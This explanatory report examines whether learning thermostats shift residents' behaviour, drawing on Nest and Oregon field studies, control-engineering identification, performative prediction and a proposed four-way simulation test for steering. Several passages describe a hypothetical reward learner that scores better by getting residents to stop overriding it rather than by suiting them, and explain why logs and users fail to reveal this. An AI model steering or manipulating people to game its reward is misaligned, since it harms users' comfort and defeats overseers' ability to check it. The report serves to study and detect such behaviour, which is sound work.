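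The researchers also couldn't observe the settings on the control group's old thermostats, and those households may have adjusted theirs just as often. We therefore can't tell how much of the 1.7 overrides a day is a change in behaviour caused by the new thermostat. We can't tell from the energy readings either, even though they cover both groups. If the new thermostat led people to set thriftier schedules but also to override them more, the two effects on gas use could cancel out.

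### What random assignment can show

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the trial starts, so any later difference in energy use beyond chance must come from the offer of a thermostat and what followed from it. That includes the schedule, the app, the comparisons with other households and people's reactions to them, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

Randomly assigning homes either a learning controller or an old dial thermostat would not isolate the effect of the learning, because the result would also include the effect of being able to turn up the heating from bed. To isolate it, a trial would have to give every home the same thermostat and switch on the learning in homes chosen at random. The thermostats that Brandon and colleagues studied had no learning rule, so their result is no evidence either way about whether a reward learner would change its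 users.

A British evaluation of the Nest thermostat, which predicts preferences from the user's adjustments, was more favourable. Park (2017), in *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat*, estimated that the thermostat's basic functions save 6 to 7 per cent of heating gas compared with a timer, a room thermostat and radiator valves. Surveys found no loss of comfort. Nest commissioned the work, and only one of the three studies behind the estimate, covering 276 homes, was randomised. The thermostat can also turn the heating down when it detects nobody at home, so some of its savings don't depend on what the user does. That might explain part of the difference from California, but the climate, the homes and the older controls also differed.

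An average saving can also hide changes in opposite directions. Bonneville Power Administration's *BPA FPUD Nest Thermostat Pilot Savings Assessment* covers 176 Nest thermostats in Washington State between 2013 and 2015. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports that average indoor temperatures fell in the same pilot, but some people raised their settings after getting the thermostat while others lowered them.

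### Teaching a thermostat that learns

Energy data cannot show what people were trying to do when they touched the thermostat. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought a Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. The participants were unusually keen on technology. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men, and many worked in software.

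Some people changed their behaviour because the new device was easier to use. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of changing the temperature. With the Nest, she adjusted the temperature from her phone. A man who woke up freezing turned up the heating from an iPad beside his bed. Both reported these changes themselves, and neither change depended on the thermostat learning anything. The woman also changed in the opposite direction from a resident who fetches a blanket because she has given up on the dial.

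Some people also changed what they did because the thermostat was learning from them. One man adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun, then found that the schedule the Nest had built from his changes was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Another man entered his schedule by hand because he didn't want the thermostat to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature too high or too low and forgot to change it before going out. Several people regularly checked the learned schedule and deleted entries they disliked.

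Yang and Newman also call this co-adaptation. The first man's case shows how override counts can mislead. He knew that the thermostat learned from his corrections, so he rationed them, going from adjusting the temperature all the time to at most three times a day. From the counts alone, it would look as if the thermostat had learned to set temperatures he liked, and a controller penalised for overrides would have recorded a large improvement.

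People often misunderstood what they were teaching the Nest. Auto-Away, a feature that saves energy when a motion sensor detects nobody, sometimes switched on while one couple were at home. Each time, the husband told the thermostat that they were still there. When Auto-Away later stopped working, he suspected that they had corrected it too often. Months later, he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place to detect movement. Another owner deleted a batch of temporary changes from his schedule, found that the Nest no longer learned from him, and assumed it was his fault.

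Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them had regular habits. Eight said the learning didn't work well. One was pleased with the Nest in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it and said, "I feel like I've lost control over it." He had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat, and the Nest had added the change to its schedule.

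These reports come from a small, unrepresentative group, so they show that some people limit, disguise and police what a thermostat learns from them, but not how common this is. The researchers also didn't interview similar people with a non-learning version of the same device, so they couldn't measure how much of the behaviour the learning caused. In some cases the learning was clearly a cause, because people have no reason to limit their adjustments to protect a schedule that doesn't learn.

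### When people stop checking

Most of this activity had faded by the time Yang, Newman and Forlizzi returned to nine of the households, 12 to 21 months after they had installed the Nest (*Making Sustainability Sustainable*, 2014). Many participants couldn't remember when they had last looked at their schedule or energy history, and some had stopped looking more than six months earlier. Most now touched the thermostat only to change the temperature. "I just have faith in it," one man said, adding that he hadn't checked whether it was doing its job.

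Before the interviews, the researchers asked everyone to send in their current schedules and energy records. In four of the nine households, the thermostat was not doing what people thought. One man's air conditioning had run while he was away at weekends, because he had not changed the empty-house setting of 80 °F (27 °C) since installation. On working days he let the house reach 85 °F (29 °C). A couple believed that their thermostats knew when they were home and what temperature they liked, but one of the two thermostats had no schedule.

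Yang and colleagues interpret this as a side effect of the Nest's success. It worked well enough that people stopped paying attention to it, so they missed chances to save energy. The novelty had also worn off, as it does with most gadgets.

If a reward learner had been running in these nine homes and losing a point for each override, its score could have risen over the year as people lost interest, even if it had got no better at choosing temperatures. This would be steering only if the controller's policy had caused the inattention. The follow-up study cannot show how often this happens, but the possibility makes a decline in overrides poor evidence that the temperatures suit people better.

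### Lowering the temperature in small steps

Seasonal Savings, an optional feature of Nest thermostats, already does something like what a far-sighted energy-saving controller might learn to do. It changes the user's temperature schedule over about three weeks to use less energy. Park describes it as reducing the temperature by fractions of a degree overnight and at other times when the user is "deemed unlikely to notice".

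Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* explains that the program can adjust the temperature for hours when nobody is home, for waking up and coming home, and for the night. In Nest's *Seasonal Savings White Paper*, which follows 368 thermostats, the night-time temperature changed first and most. Changes while people were awake came later and were smaller. If the user turned the temperature back up, the program sometimes slowed down or stopped. In an example on a Google help page, a user reverses a cut of 2 °F and the thermostat then makes "more subtle changes next week".

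Seasonal Savings resembles ACHE's tests of dimmer lights in Mozer's house, since a cut stays in place unless somebody objects. But descriptions of Seasonal Savings present it as a procedure that its designers wrote, with no mention of a reward that it learns to increase. It can still show how people respond to such a strategy, even if no controller discovered the strategy by itself.

Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017) reports the most informative test. All the homes already had a Nest, and some were randomly selected for consideration for the program, so the evaluators could separate the effect of the program's small steps from the effect of owning a smart thermostat. The selected homes that passed a technical check received an invitation.

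| | Winter 2016/17 | Summer 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostats invited | 8,565 | 3,495 |
| Accepted | 78% | 80% |
| Dropped out later | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Cut in heating or cooling time, per accepting thermostat | 4.75% | 0.81% |

People who accept such an offer may differ from those who refuse, so comparing the two would be misleading. The evaluators instead compared everyone randomly chosen to receive the offer with everyone who was not, then scaled up the difference to account for those who never took part. In winter, the average setpoint was 0.52 °F lower across the whole selected group, or about 0.7 °F (0.4 °C) lower per participating thermostat.

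That figure is the saving that remained after users had made their corrections, and the evaluators found no sign that it declined before the end of the heating season. The British trial offered the program to about 10,000 homes, and the 85 per cent that accepted saved a similar amount, 4.5 per cent of their heating gas.

Although the program's adjustments are meant to be too small to perceive, over half of the participants who answered the Oregon survey said they had noticed temperature changes. A third of them felt that the changes made their homes less comfortable and overrode some or all of the adjustments. This is surprising given the average change, because by the comfort equation used in the smart-home simulation, a drop of 0.4 °C moves the predicted mean vote of a lightly active person by less than a tenth of a point. But the temperature changed by more than the average in some hours,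 and people who had just read an email about the program may have been looking out for a colder bedroom. The survey also reached only a small share of the homes, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to answer.

Even so, the drop-out rate of under 5 per cent understates the discomfort. Nest supplied the figure, which counted people who opted out, restored their old schedules or otherwise caused the program to pause or end early. Someone who felt cold and occasionally turned up the heat in the bedroom would still count as a successful participant. Energy Trust later tested a similar service from another company without surveying the customers. According to Energy Trust of Oregon's *Resideo Thermostat Optimization Pilot Evaluation Report*, the evaluators estimated comfort from opt-out rates and the earlier Seasonal Savings surveys.

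The first pilot's evaluators suggested reducing opt-outs and overrides by making less aggressive temperature changes and by emphasising money and energy savings in messages to participants. The gentler changes would suit users better, while the messages would make users less inclined to object. The evaluators proposed both openly, and a customer who accepts a cooler night to save money may be making a good choice.

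Google Nest (2024) says that dozens of randomised trials have now measured the savings from the program. Using such trials to choose between versions of the program could favour the one whose cuts users were least likely to reverse. This would be similar to the selection among learners that Krueger and colleagues studied. Google's summary does not indicate that the company used the trials this way.

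### Peak-demand events

Utilities also use thermostats to reduce demand for a few hours at a time, with varying degrees of user involvement. In the California trials, the utility sent alerts on 18 days asking customers to save electricity in the afternoon, and customers chose whether to respond. On those days, homes with the smart thermostat used 4 per cent less electricity than they otherwise would have. The hourly pattern suggests that they cut back before the peak period began and started using more again before it ended, although few of the hourly estimates are statistically significant. Alerts from the state's grid operator had no measurable effect.

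During a utility-controlled event, the thermostat changes the temperature itself. ITPro's *Google makes Seasonal Savings free for all Nest owners* describes a Nest program in which people sign up once and the thermostat then alters the temperature on a handful of summer afternoons when demand is high. A user who overrides the change may be too hot, or may simply have come home to an unexpectedly warm house. Because these events are rare and short, they also give people little time to form a habit.

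Combining programs makes users' reactions harder to interpret. In the later Oregon pilot, a utility's peak-demand service conflicted with the program adjusting schedules. According to an Energy Trust employee, a Seasonal Savings participant in the earlier pilot received a message about a different utility's peak-demand program, which the participant had never joined. This is only an anecdote, but someone in that position could easily override one program because of something they had heard about another.

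### Can the preferred temperature move?

If people corrected the Oregon thermostats less and less because they had come to like cooler rooms, the program would have changed their preferences. Research on adaptive comfort gives some reason to think this is possible. The temperature people find comfortable depends on their thermal history, meaning the temperatures they have lived with over the past days, months or years. People dress differently and open windows as the weather changes, and they also come to expect different conditions.

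The American comfort standard, ASHRAE 55, expresses this as an equation for buildings that people cool by opening windows:

$$T_{\text{comfort}} = 0.31\,T_{\text{out}} + 17.8$$

Here $T_{\text{out}}$ is the recent average outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius. Richard de Dear and Gail Brager derived the equation in the 1990s from a dataset of about 21,000 comfort ratings in 160 buildings, using only the ratings from naturally ventilated buildings. When the outdoor average rises from 15 to 25 °C, the comfortable indoor temperature rises from about 22.5 to 25.6 °C.

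A European standard, which draws on surveys in offices, has a similar slope of 0.33 and also specifies how quickly the past fades. It calculates the outdoor average as

$$T_{\text{rm}} = 0.2\,\big(T_{-1} + 0.8\,T_{-2} + 0.64\,T_{-3} + \dots\big)$$

where $T_{-1}$ is yesterday's mean temperature, $T_{-2}$ is that of the day before, and so on. After a lasting change in the weather, half of the shift in comfort temperature has arrived in about three days and nine-tenths in about ten. The equation is the same for warming and cooling, so it assumes that people adjust back as quickly as they adjusted in the first place.

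These numbers describe how comfort follows the weather in buildings where people can open a window, and they don't separate changes in expectation from changes in clothing. They therefore shouldn't be applied directly to a thermostat. The equations don't predict, for example, that a resident will come to prefer 19 °C because the thermostat drifts down to it in January. They do suggest caution about gradual programs. If people adjusted to indoor temperatures at anything like this speed, a three-week program would give them time to get used to each small step before the next, and they would rarely override the thermostat.

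The field studies contain a few hints about homes. Before studying the Nest owners, Yang and colleagues had asked 16 people with ordinary thermostats to keep diaries. One woman normally raised the heating from 64 to 70 °F (18 to 21 °C) when she got home in winter. Once she forgot, and realised only after her husband had come home two days in a row and said the house was cold. She concluded that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they think. But her husband did notice the cold, and her not noticing it for two days doesn't mean her preference had changed. She was surprised to find the setting wrong because she still thought she wanted 70 °F.

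The Oregon data are much larger but no easier to interpret on this point. The lower setpoints lasted all winter, which could mean that people had come to like them, couldn't feel the difference, or felt it but didn't think half a degree was worth adjusting the thermostat. The program's changes stay in the schedule until somebody removes them, and the evaluators measured the setpoints while the changes were still there. They recommended a follow-up the next winter, which would show whether the savings last. To find out whether preferences had changed, they would also have had to clear the schedules and let people choose again.

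Measurements showed that thousands of households accepted a slightly cooler home for a season. Whether any of them changed their minds about what is comfortable is a matter of interpretation. For many, it would be wrong even to call this a behaviour shift, because a person who sleeps through a slightly cooler night is doing what she would have done anyway.

### Habits, control and interrupted activities

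In their review, Korus-Du and colleagues name "automation versus agency" as one of four main tensions in research on smart home heating. They say that relying too much on automation may disrupt established habits and add to the work of running a household, and that people may respond by avoiding information about the system and no longer monitoring it. Too much automation may also weaken residents' sense of control over their homes. They argue that automated heating should remain visible to residents and easy to correct.

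This matches much of what the Nest owners said. Checking the schedule was a new chore that came with the thermostat, and most owners later gave it up. The man who felt he had lost control could still change the temperature whenever he liked, but he could no longer predict how the thermostat would respond to the change. However, the review describes these effects as possibilities, and as a scoping review it maps the field without estimating how common or strong they are. It supports the view that automation can change habits, but it doesn't show how much a particular controller changes them.

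None of these field studies counted task switching, which Suman and colleagues observed in their simulated occupants. The California log recorded temperatures, setpoints and the state of the heating and cooling, and the Oregon evaluators used running times, setpoints, bills and surveys. Neither set of data could show whether someone had stopped reading because the room was cold. In the diaries, which came closest, the people with ordinary thermostats noted when members of the household came home, left and went to sleep, how comfortable they felt and why they changed the temperature. The Nest owners kept similar notes. Neither group recorded what they were doing between these events, or whether they finished it.

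One diary nevertheless describes an interruption that a thermostat clearly caused. A software developer was working at home when the room became uncomfortably warm. He found that Auto-Away had registered the house as empty and let the temperature rise to about 80 °F (27 °C). He lowered it to 73 °F (23 °C) and switched the feature off. He didn't trust the switch, so he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours so that its sensor would detect him. The thermostat could gain no reward from this, so this was incidental influence. A log of overrides would have recorded only one correction.

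## Why is a controller's influence on its user hard to observe?

A household goes through each winter only once, either with a learning thermostat or without one. The smart-home simulation could run the same occupant both ways, but in a real home someone has to use the thermostat's log to infer what people would have done without the thermostat, and the log is usually consistent with more than one answer.

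### One drift, two explanations

Suppose a resident's preferred temperature changes each day by

$$m - ks$$

Here $m$ is the natural change in the user's preferred temperature, which would have happened with any thermostat. The controller sets the room $s$ degrees below her preferred temperature, and $k$ measures how strongly she adapts to that gap. Over 100 days her preferred temperature falls from 21 to 19 °C, or 0.02 °C a day, while the controller keeps $s$ at 0.2.

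The controller caused the whole fall if $k = 0.1$ and $m = 0$, and none of it if $k = 0$ and $m = -0.02$. Any pair with $m = 0.2k - 0.02$ fits equally well. One such pair is $k = 0.15$ and $m = 0.01$, which would mean that she would have come to like a warmer room without the controller's influence.

A longer log measures the daily drift more precisely but doesn't help divide it between $m$ and $k$. All these explanations predict the same drift on every day that $s$ stays at 0.2. Their predictions differ only for days when $s$ has another value, and the log contains no such days. If the controller had matched her preference exactly, for example, the drift would have stopped if she was adapting to it and continued if she wasn't. A constant gap is also plausible in practice, because a controller that had learned how much cold she tolerates might keep the temperature about that far below her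 preference as it fell.

Letting $s$ vary is not enough either if something else, such as the weather, affects both $s$ and the resident's preference. Suppose the controller saves energy by setting the room 0.3 °C below her preference in cold weeks and 0.1 °C below it in mild ones. She doesn't adapt to the controller at all, but her preference follows the weather, as research on thermal adaptation suggests it might, and falls by 0.03 °C a day in cold weeks and 0.01 °C a day in mild ones. The logged drift is then always 0.1 times the gap, so an analyst who ignored the weather would confidently conclude that $k = 0.1$, when it is really 0. Recording the weather would help only if the controller sometimes chose different gaps in the same weather.

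### The same problem in control engineering

Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name of closed-loop identification. They want to know how a process responds to its controls, but the only records come from a time when a controller was reacting to the process. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, gives a small example, here with the controller's strength written as $c$:

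$$y_t + a\,y_{t-1} = b\,u_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad u_t = -c\,y_t$$

The process has output $y$, the controller applies $u$, and $e$ is random disturbance. The number to find is $b$, the effect of the controller on the process. Putting the controller's rule into the process equation gives

$$y_t = -(a + bc)\,y_{t-1} + e_t$$

so the data reveal only the sum $a + bc$. With $a = -0.9$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.4$, the sum is −0.7. It is also −0.7 with $a = -0.7$ and $b = 0$, which describes a process that the controller doesn't affect.

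Pelckmans shows that running the controller at two different strengths solves the problem, because it gives two equations for the two unknowns. An outside signal unrelated to the disturbances also works. For a common class of models, *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that adding a probing signal to a controller with a constant target is sufficient, provided the signal varies enough. But the controls have to move a good deal for identification to work, and good control often means moving them little. A thermostat that keeps a home at a steady temperature therefore produces a log with very little information about its effect on the people there.

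A controller's influence can sometimes be estimated despite feedback. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977) report in *Identification of processes in closed loop* that some common methods fail when a controller is running, but that choosing the model with the smallest prediction errors gives correct estimates in a number of cases. In *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009) call an experiment informative if any two different models in the chosen set would make different predictions from its data. They show that a sufficiently complex controller can make an experiment informative without an outside signal.

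The small example shows how complexity helps. If the controller also reacts to the previous output, so that $u_t = -c_1 y_t - c_2 y_{t-1}$, then

$$y_t = -(a + bc_1)\,y_{t-1} - bc_2\,y_{t-2} + e_t$$

The logged values of $u$ and $y$ give $c_2$, and the last coefficient then gives $b$. This works because the model assumes that the process itself depends on only one past step. That assumption may be well founded for a valve, but a resident may adapt to the temperatures of the whole past week. The analysis would then wrongly attribute the effect of her own memory to the controller.

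### Predictions that come true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem in machine learning, where predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, the road forecast to be fastest stops being the fastest once enough drivers follow the forecast (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

Perdomo and colleagues' central idea is performative stability. A model $\theta^*$ is stable if it is the best predictor of the outcomes that appear when people act on its own predictions:

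$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $D(\theta^*)$ is the distribution of outcomes while $\theta^*$ is in use, and $\ell$ is the prediction error. Suppose a thermostat predicts that a resident will want 19 °C and heats the room to 19. If she asks for 21 at first but gets used to 19 and stops asking, the prediction becomes correct. Retraining on the new data then leaves the prediction unchanged, and a developer who checks only accuracy will see that it is high but not that the thermostat changed the resident's behaviour.

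*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated in a demanding sense and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is its average error on the outcomes it helps to bring about. Calibration means, for example, that events given a 10 per cent chance happen 10 per cent of the time. In an invented example, a thermostat forecasts whether its user will override it each day, and its forecasts are self-fulfilling. If it always forecasts a 50 per cent chance, the user overrides it on half of all days, and if it always forecasts 10 per cent, on a tenth. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their average squared errors are 0.25 and 0.09. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a controller doesn't influence its user.

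A model's predictions depend on the person, so people who receive different predictions might have had different outcomes anyway. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) make this point in *Actions Have Consequences* with cases such as palliative care, where a prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withhold curative treatment. Patients with that prediction may die more often because of it, or because the model correctly identified those who were already dying. Similarly, homes that a thermostat keeps at 19 °C may have fewer overrides than homes it keeps at 21 °C only because it chose 19 °C for people who like cool rooms.

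Gower-Winter and Krempl's remedy is to assign predictions at random, but this can still miss small effects. Their formula for the simplest case shows that distinguishing a 30 per cent daily chance of an override from a 25 per cent chance takes about 610 days at each setting, or nearly seven winters in total for one home with a six-month heating season. Distinguishing 30 from 28 per cent takes about 3,950 days at each setting. These figures are optimistic, because a trial of that size would detect a real difference only about half the time, and the formula treats each day as independent of the last. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with the available trials "regions of indistinguishability".

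### Estimating influence without an experiment

Sometimes ordinary life supplies the variation that an experimenter would otherwise have to create. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, work out when this is enough. They have digital platforms such as video sites in mind, but they treat the platform as a controller, so the argument carries over:

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + q(u_{t-1})$$

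The user's behaviour $x_t$ depends on their earlier behaviour, the controller's last action $u_{t-1}$ and outside shocks $\xi_t$. The controller's action depends on the user's current behaviour and on its own previous action. We want to estimate $g$, the controller's influence on the user.

Cheng and colleagues prove that records of $x$ and $u$ identify this influence if outside shocks affect the user's behaviour at two steps in a row and the controller is responsive, meaning that its actions change when the user's behaviour does.

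To measure how Tuesday's thermostat setting affects a resident's behaviour on Wednesday, we need to compare weeks in which she behaved the same way on Tuesday but the thermostat chose different settings. Because the thermostat follows a fixed rule, this can happen only if its setting on Monday also differed. If an unexpected guest caused Monday's difference, that difference is unrelated to her habits, so any later difference in her behaviour is due to the thermostat. Another unexpected event has to affect her behaviour on Tuesday. Without it, her behaviour that day might follow entirely from Monday's events, and the two weeks would never match.

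If all the relationships are linear, a single shock can be enough, provided the record covers at least two steps and the controller's responses over those steps vary enough. Longer records make these conditions easier to meet because the extra days show the disturbance working its way through the system, whereas in the drift example extra days were useless.

Homes meet these conditions rather poorly. The shocks have to be independent from one step to the next, but a cold spell or a bout of flu lasts for days. In the model, only the most recent step has a direct effect, but a habit may take months to form. A controller that holds a constant gap, as in the drift example, isn't responsive. The method also estimates the effect of one action on the next step, whereas a thermostat's influence might build up over a winter.

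Limited data is another obstacle. Cheng and colleagues tested one of their estimators on a simulated recommender, using 751 ratings from a single simulated user whose reactions depended on the last three recommendations. When the estimator used one step of history, it put the average rating after a certain kind of recommendation at 4.74, close to the true 4.76. With three steps, four of the 27 combinations it needed never occurred in the log. A home that produced one record a day would take over two years to collect 751 records.

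### Overrides as both reward and evidence

The drift example assumed that the log showed the resident's preferred temperature, but a real log records overrides instead. Suppose she overrides the thermostat whenever the room is more than 1 °C below her preference. If she prefers 21 °C and the room is at 19.5 °C, she overrides it. She would stop if her preference fell to 20.4 °C, or if she still wanted 21 °C but became willing to tolerate a gap of 1.6 °C. The log would look the same in both cases. The resident who gives up on the dial is the extreme case of the second change. If the controller loses a point per override, the developer can't use the reward to check on it, because the reward is calculated from the same overrides.

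Medicine has a similar difficulty, which *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) traces to work from the 1980s. Doctors may use a diagnostic test to decide whether to biopsy a patient, so they may never learn whether a negative result was correct. Similarly, a thermostat that keeps a room at 19 °C because nobody objects collects no evidence about whether the resident would now choose 21 °C.

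A fall in overrides is hard to interpret, as a field study in England shows. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 10 households used an app called Squid, which controlled one radiator and learned from people's adjustments what temperature they wanted at each energy price. Squid predicted preferences and did not learn by reward. People used it normally for three weeks. The researchers had told participants to expect interference, and over the next four weeks they secretly made the app choose lower temperatures six times.

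Households made an average of 31 manual adjustments in the first three weeks and about 20 in the next four, so the weekly rate halved, from roughly ten to five. A controller penalised for overrides would have incurred about half the weekly penalty in the weeks when someone was deliberately making the room colder. McAreavey and colleagues think the resets led some users to disengage. One participant, who had stopped retraining the app after resetting it, told the interviewers, "I gave up, because what's the point". But the counts are also consistent with the novelty of the app wearing off, or with a change in the weather, which was probably getting milder as the study ran from late January into March.

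### Reasons and housemates missing from the log

Squid's model received the energy price and the chosen temperature, but not the reason for the choice. One mother said she considered whether her sons were there and how cold it was before she considered the price. The app still used each of her adjustments to estimate how sensitive she was to price, so if her sons had moved out, it could have recorded a change in her price sensitivity. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between price and any participant's choices, perhaps partly because participants were not actually paying those prices.

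Tariffs can shift behaviour too. McAreavey and colleagues used prices from 2019 because the energy crisis had pushed the real tariff up to its cap nearly all the time. If a household had installed a new thermostat, the difference between its heating in early 2023 and two winters before would have included the effect of the crisis as well as any effect of the thermostat.

A change in who is at home can look like a change in preference. Suppose one housemate likes 21 °C, the other likes 19 °C, and whichever one is home sets the temperature. Their preferences stay the same, but the one who likes 21 °C is home on three-quarters of evenings at first and a quarter of them 50 days later. The average chosen temperature then falls from 20.5 to 19.5 °C, or 0.02 °C a day, which is the same drift as before.

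A controller that knew who was present could avoid this mistake. The controller in Suman's thesis had to infer who was present, and its accuracy fell from 98 per cent with two simulated occupants to 67 per cent with five. If a third of the entries in a log name the wrong person, a small change in any one person's behaviour is hard to find.

A more basic problem is that the controller Suman and colleagues designed recognises people by their preferences, so if its influence changed someone's preference, it would start to mistake that person for someone else. Suppose the same two housemates' choices each typically vary by a degree around their preferred temperature. If the first housemate's preference drifts from 21 to 19.5 °C and they choose 19.5, a controller with no other information would calculate a 73 per cent probability that the other housemate made the choice. It would therefore attribute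 the evidence of the shift to the wrong person. This kind of recognition is useful for choosing a comfortable setting, but a study of changing preferences needs some other way to tell people apart, such as their phones.

A user's activities are even harder to infer. The simulated home received its occupant's activity as an input, but an ordinary thermostat has at most a motion sensor, which can't detect when someone switches tasks.

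### What users notice

Asking people whether the heating has changed their behaviour might help fill the gaps in the log. The Squid study tested how much people notice, under conditions that made noticing fairly easy. Before the interference began, participants had half an hour of training with a live demonstration, and they could earn £10 for each incident they diagnosed. The researchers timed the incidents for when participants said they were usually at home. The changes were large and sudden, with settings as low as 7 °C, and the radiator valve buzzed as it moved.

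Participants caught some incidents, often by finding entries in the app's log that nobody in the household had made. All the participants said incidents with such entries were the easiest to detect. The hardest were those in which the app seemed to be following its normal logic. Several people missed these, including one who had noticed something odd in the log but dismissed it because nothing else looked wrong. Another couple saw that a learned setting was off, but they had been out when it changed. One participant said she had probably "detected what I expected".

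Some also raised false alarms, for example by treating any unusual reading on a dial as proof of interference. One woman said she could never be sure whether she had caused a strange reading herself, because her own adjustments could move the same dial. This is the drift example from the user's side, and more information on the screen didn't resolve it. Before the interference began, participants had ranked the app's most detailed charts of what it had learned as the least used of six features.

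The study had 18 participants, nearly all university-educated, so it can't establish how often users in general would miss a change. It also involved a single radiator, and one participant said she would have paid more attention if the app had controlled every radiator in her home. Still, a gradual influence would be much harder to spot than these incidents. Squid's valve accepted settings in steps of half a degree, so a drift of 0.02 °C a day would move the setting once every 25 days.

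In the Oregon survey on Nest's schedule changes, over half of respondents had noticed changes that were meant to be imperceptible, which is some evidence that users can observe a controller's influence. But they had agreed to a program that they knew would alter their heating, and they noticed a change in temperature, not in their own preferences. If a resident's preferred temperature has fallen along with the room's, she has no discomfort to alert her and may sincerely report that the thermostat has always kept the house the way she likes it.

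## How can a controller be tested for steering before it is installed?

A developer can run a simulated household through the same winter more than once. They can save the simulated occupant's state on 1 November, run the simulation until spring with a fixed schedule, then restart from the saved state with a learning controller. If the weather, energy prices and unexpected guests are identical in both runs, any difference in the occupant's behaviour is due to the controller. The developer can also read the occupant's preferred temperature directly, which no real log contains, and can stop the occupant from learning. Stopping the occupant from learning is the most useful option for detecting steering, because a controller can't gain from trying to change fixed habits.

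### A four-way comparison

The comparison pairs two controllers with two versions of the same occupant. One controller learns by reward and the other follows a script, such as a fixed timetable. One version of the occupant can adapt its habits. The other still turns up the dial when it is cold, but always by the rule it followed before the controller arrived.

1. Train the occupant in a home with an ordinary dial until its routine settles, then save it.
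2. Run the scripted controller with a frozen copy and with an adaptable copy.
3. Train the learning controller separately with each copy, restoring the occupant to its saved state at the start of every simulated winter.
4. Stop the controller's learning and random trials, then score all four pairs over new winters with the same reward formula.

The invented resident who gives up on the dial shows what the results might look like. As before, serving her costs a thermostat 2 points a day, while ignoring her costs 4 a day until she gives up, which takes five ignored days on average. A frozen copy of her never gives up. These are the expected totals over 100 days for a schedule that serves her and for a far-sighted learning thermostat:

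| | Frozen resident | Adaptable resident |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | −200 | −200 |
| Learning thermostat | −200 | −20 |

The learning thermostat scores 180 points more with the adaptable resident than with the frozen one, while the schedule scores the same with both. The developer can then take the policy that the thermostat learned with the adaptable resident and test it on the frozen one. It loses 400 points, twice as many as a policy that served the frozen resident would lose. Ignoring the adaptable resident therefore scores better only because she changes, which suggests steering.

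Now suppose that she never gives up, but starts keeping a blanket on the sofa and stops making her one daily override, whichever thermostat she has. Both scores for the adaptable resident improve to −100, the cost of the energy. The schedule doesn't optimise a reward, so a shift of the same size under both controllers points to incidental influence.

Some results would be harder to interpret, because the thermostat may only be following a change that the occupant made for its own reasons. For example, an adaptable occupant might move its workout to the coolest hour of the day, and the thermostat might then learn to leave the heating off at that hour. Whether or not the thermostat caused the move, it would score better, and its new settings would not suit a frozen occupant who still exercises in the evening. The order of events in the simulation helps to tell the two cases apart, and so does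 another training run in which the thermostat loses points only for the overrides that the frozen occupant would have made. If the workout still moves in that run, the thermostat's reward for the move probably didn't cause it.

### What to record

Five measures are enough to separate the main cases. The table shows how each would probably differ from its value with the fixed schedule.

| Case | Overrides | Switches per hour | Completed activities | Occupant reward | Controller reward |
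|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller fits well | Fewer | Same | Same | Higher | Higher |
| The controller fits badly | More | More | Fewer | Lower | Lower |
| The occupant gives up on the dial | Fewer | Same | Same | Lower | Higher |
| A cold room drives the occupant to another activity | Fewer | More | Fewer | Lower | Higher |

Only the occupant's own reward distinguishes a controller that suits the occupant from one whose occupant has given up. Completed activities matter because an occupant can switch often and still finish everything. The developer should plot each measure over time as well as averaging it.

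### Testing the training method

Before simulating a home at all, a developer can check whether a training method that is meant to produce a short-sighted controller really does. Krueger and colleagues built a very simple game for this purpose and called it a unit test, the programmer's term for a small check on one part of a system. At each step the learner either "cooperates" with its future self or "defects". Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point at the next step:

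| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, so a learner with a discount factor of 0 should defect every time, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. For a thermostat, cooperating would mean ignoring the resident today so that she overrides it less often tomorrow.

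The researchers added the population-based training described earlier, which copies the best of many learners over the worst, to REINFORCE. REINFORCE is a standard method that makes an action more likely when high reward follows it. It passed the test on its own but often failed with this addition, especially when the copying was frequent. The researchers also replaced the copying with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learner according to its total reward over one or more steps. This also failed, but only when the total covered more than one step.

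Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs, including three of the five runs described earlier. All 30 runs had an unusual start, with the previous action set to "cooperate" and the learner given one artificial memory of defecting and losing half a point. Without this start, it always learned to defect. The results show that Q-learning can fail, and it still failed in runs of 50,000 steps. But because the failures depended on this start, they don't indicate how often Q-learning would fail in a thermostat.

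Another version of the test is designed for preference predictors, which have no reward. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way passed this test, but those trained with population-based training again often failed.

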